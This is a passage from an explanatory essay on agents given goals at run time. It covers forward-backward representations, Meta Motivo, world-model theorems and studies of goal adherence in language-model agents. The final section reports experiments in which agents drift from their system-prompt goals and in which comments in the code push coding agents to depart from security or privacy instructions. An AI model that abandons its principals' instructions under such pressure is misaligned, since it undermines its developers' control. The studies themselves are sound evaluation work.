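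In Ms. Pac-Man, however, *B* received only the player's position. Touati and Ollivier recommend this kind of shortcut when designers know what the reward will depend on, because preparing for all possible rewards may require long exploration and a large *d*. With this shortcut, the agent could not be given a goal about anything else on the screen.

### What a short vector leaves out

A vector of *d* numbers can't hold every detail of a reward function. Touati and Ollivier note that the agent treats any reward uncorrelated with *B* as zero.

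Suppose an agent can walk to any of three rooms and stay there, and its training data contain each room equally often. With *d* = 2, its backward vectors are (1, 0) for room 1 and (0, 1) for both room 2 and room 3. Because rooms 2 and 3 have the same vector, *F* and *B* predict that an agent heading for either one will spend half its time in each.

| Reward in rooms 1, 2 and 3 | Vector *z* | Reward the agent expects from each room | Agent's choice | Best choice |
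|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1/3, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | Room 1 | Room 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | (0, 2/3) | 0, 1, 1 | Room 2 or 3 | Room 2 or 3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | (0, 1/3) | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | Room 2 or 3 | Room 2 |
| 0.2, 1, −1 | (1/15, 0) | 0.2, 0, 0 | Room 1 | Room 2 |

The last reward is the sum of (0.2, 0, 0), which the vector can represent, and (0, 1, −1), which it can't. The agent therefore goes to room 1 and earns 0.2 instead of 1. If the rewards in rooms 2 and 3 were 1,000 and −1,000, the vector would be the same and the loss would be almost 1,000.

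A third number would solve the problem by giving each room its own direction. An agent specialized for the last reward wouldn't need that number, so the loss is evidence only against runtime orthogonality.

Touati and Ollivier saw a similar loss in a maze. With 25 dimensions, the agent often stopped right next to its goal, while 75 dimensions represented the reward much more sharply. They expect a small *d* to preserve the broad layout of a reward but blur its local details, so such an agent should be better at reaching the right area than the exact location.

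Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact forward-backward representation needs *d* to be at least the number of state-action pairs. If *d* is smaller, the agent's estimate of the best possible value is always wrong by an arbitrarily large amount for some rewards. In a continuous world, the exact representation needs infinitely many dimensions, so no neural network can express it, however large. Compressing the world therefore avoids the long list of states but gives up a guarantee that covers every reward.

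Training causes a separate problem, because the networks have to predict a policy that depends on the networks. Zheng and colleagues trained the method for 100,000 steps in a world with only three states and three actions, and it didn't converge to an exact solution. Their simpler version learns predictions for the fixed policy that generated the data, then improves on that policy once for each new reward. It converged within 40,000 steps, but it may miss the best policy if reaching it takes several rounds of improvement.

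In standard simulations, the simpler version raised the average score on new rewards from 246 to 645 for a four-legged robot and from 271 to 378 for a running robot, but lowered it from 400 to 379 for a walking robot. It scored 3 at moving a cube, while another method scored 30. All these methods accept new rewards, but they differ greatly in which ones they handle well.

### Which goals the training prepares for

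Training *F* and *B* requires no reward, but the computer still has to pick values of *z*, each of which stands for a kind of task. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore calls the method "pseudo reward-free". *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that learning a representation this way requires choosing rewards or policies in advance. An agent can practice on random tasks, but a designer who expects certain goals can make better use of a limited network by favoring those goals.

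The agent also needs a good vector for the reward it receives. A common method picks the vector that reproduces the reward with the smallest average squared error over all states. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that this fit can be inaccurate in the states with the highest rewards and lead to a poor policy. The agent could therefore do poorly on a goal that depends on a few rare states, even if another vector would have led to a better policy.

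These methods usually assume that someone can supply a list of states with their rewards, but nobody has such a list when the reward is a person's approval. Bagot (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, proposes that the agent use its stored policies to explore until it finds what earns a reward. The agent then has to learn part of its goal by trial and error, although it already knows how to move around its environment.

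### Meta Motivo

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published comparison in this line of work. The researchers trained a forward-backward model called Meta Motivo to control the 23 joints of a simulated human body, using 358 numbers that describe the body's position and movement. Because such a body falls over easily and random exploration rarely leads to useful movements, they added about 29 hours of recorded human motion and rewarded the model during training for moving in similar ways.

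The researchers then gave the agent 45 reward functions, for behaviors such as jumping and moving forward, without training it further. For comparison, they used TD3, a standard learning algorithm, to train a separate agent from scratch for each reward.

| Agent | Average reward over 45 tasks | Share of specialists' score |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, one per reward | 249.7 | 100% |
| Planner that uses the simulator itself | 178.5 | 71% |
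| Meta Motivo, 25 million parameters | 151.7 | 61% |
| Meta Motivo, 288 million parameters | 179.9 | 72% |

The smaller Meta Motivo model took about 12 seconds to turn a reward into a vector and act for 300 steps, whereas the planner took at least 30 minutes. Training 45 specialists takes far more simulator experience than training one general model, if each gets the same 30 million steps.

Part of the gap of 28% to 39% comes from the human motion data rather than from the replaceable goal. The specialists earned more reward partly by moving in ways no person would. The 50 people who compared video clips judged that Meta Motivo and the specialists solved the reward tasks about equally often, but they found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and the specialists more human-like in only 4%.

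The motion data also made Meta Motivo better suited to some goals than others. It had trouble with movements on the ground and other tasks far from the recordings. When asked to reach one of 50 poses, the smaller model succeeded 48% of the time and the larger one 66%, compared with 98% for specialists. Because Meta Motivo senses only its own body, it can't pursue goals that involve navigating a place or handling objects. Tirinzoni and colleagues suggest that adding perception might require planning or further learning after the goal arrives, which would remove some of the speed advantage.

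*BFM-Zero* (2025) applied the same approach to a real robot, the Unitree G1. The robot can track motions, reach poses and respond to new reward functions without retraining, which shows that a physical machine can be given different goals at run time. But the researchers had to add penalties and bonuses during training and vary the simulated physics to prepare it for the real world, so its skills still depend on what they expected it to do.

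### What an agent for many goals must know

Neither *F* nor *B* is an explicit map of the world, although Touati and Ollivier compare the two together to one. An agent might conceivably be good at many goals without knowing how its world works at all. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this is impossible under certain conditions:

- The world has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one.
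- The rules never change, every state can be reached from every other, and there are at least two actions.
- The agent's policy takes a goal as an input and contains no randomness.
- For every goal made up of at most *n* stages, the agent succeeds at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent.

A goal can be a sequence, such as "reach the workshop, then press the switch", or a choice between sequences. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its actions can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ with

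$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof gives the agent a series of choices. Suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time. Pressing the left button commits the agent to getting at most *k* openings in ten pulls, and pressing the right button commits it to getting more than *k*. If *k* is 6, the chances of success are 35% for left and 65% for right, so a competent agent presses right. If *k* is 7, they are 62% and 38%, so it presses left. The switch at *k* = 7 reveals that the door opens about 70% of the time, even if no part of the agent obviously stores that number.

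For an event with a probability of one half and a *δ* of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.1 when the agent can handle goals with 51 stages and 0.01 when it can handle 5,001. But if an event has a probability of 0.001, the error for an agent that handles 51 stages can be more than six times the probability itself. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a generally competent agent knows enough for a goal that depends on rare events.

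Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the last condition, but the estimates were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

An agent that cares only about the next step is an exception. Richens and colleagues show that nobody can recover the probabilities from its policy, even if it is optimal for every such goal. The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent with only one goal. This fits Millidge's argument that flexibility takes a lot of resources, and makes part of that requirement exact: an agent can't be good at many long goals without learning how its world works.

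The theorem also gives some support to runtime orthogonality. The proof uses only a small set of simple goals, and Richens and colleagues point out that an agent good at these has enough information, in principle, to pursue any well-defined goal in the same world. But they stress that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this information for planning. An agent could have the information it needs for a new goal and still lack a procedure for turning that information into actions.

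*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the conditions. The result still holds for agents that see only part of the state, and for agents that randomize their choices as long as *δ* is below one half. Randomizing makes the recovered model less accurate, but the agent still needs knowledge of the world.

### Goals in a prompt

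Language-model agents, which take a goal as ordinary text, are the most familiar machines that accept new goals at run time. Several tests have measured how well they stick to those goals.

A model may fail because it lacks a skill or because it doesn't apply the skills it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two by comparing a model's performance with what its measured abilities should allow. It tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks, and most of the models did not make full use of their abilities.

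*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent in small grid worlds where the prompt told it to reach a certain square. When a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to collect a key first, it succeeded every time. When there was a key but no door, the key was useless and the task should have been easier, but the agent reached its goal less often than in the same kind of world without a key. The paper suggests that the agent had learned from games that keys lead to progress, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

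Agents can also drift from a goal after spending time on another one. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift, gave agents a goal in a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) and then had them pursue a different goal for a while. In one example, the competing goals were to maximize profits and to hold stocks in companies with low emissions. The longer the agents spent on the second goal, the further they tended to move from the first, both in their actions and in what they said their goal was. At the longest phases, Claude 3.5 Haiku drifted less than GPT-4o. Much newer models have since replaced both, so these results describe an earlier generation.

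Training can also make some prompted goals harder to keep than their opposites. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave three models instructions to favor one value over another, such as convenience over security, and also tested the reverse. Comments in the code then pushed the agents towards the opposing value. The agents departed from instructions to put convenience first more readily than from instructions to put security first. They also followed instructions to favor privacy more reliably than the reverse, but the pressure sometimes led them to depart from instructions favoring either privacy or security.

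This is clear evidence against full runtime orthogonality in these models, because changing the prompt doesn't replace everything that guides their behavior. It is much weaker evidence that limited resources favor certain goals. A developer who trains a model to care about security wants it to resist instructions that endanger it, and different training might reverse the preference. The experiment tested only values related to safety, so it doesn't show whether agents would abandon a harmless but unusual goal as easily.
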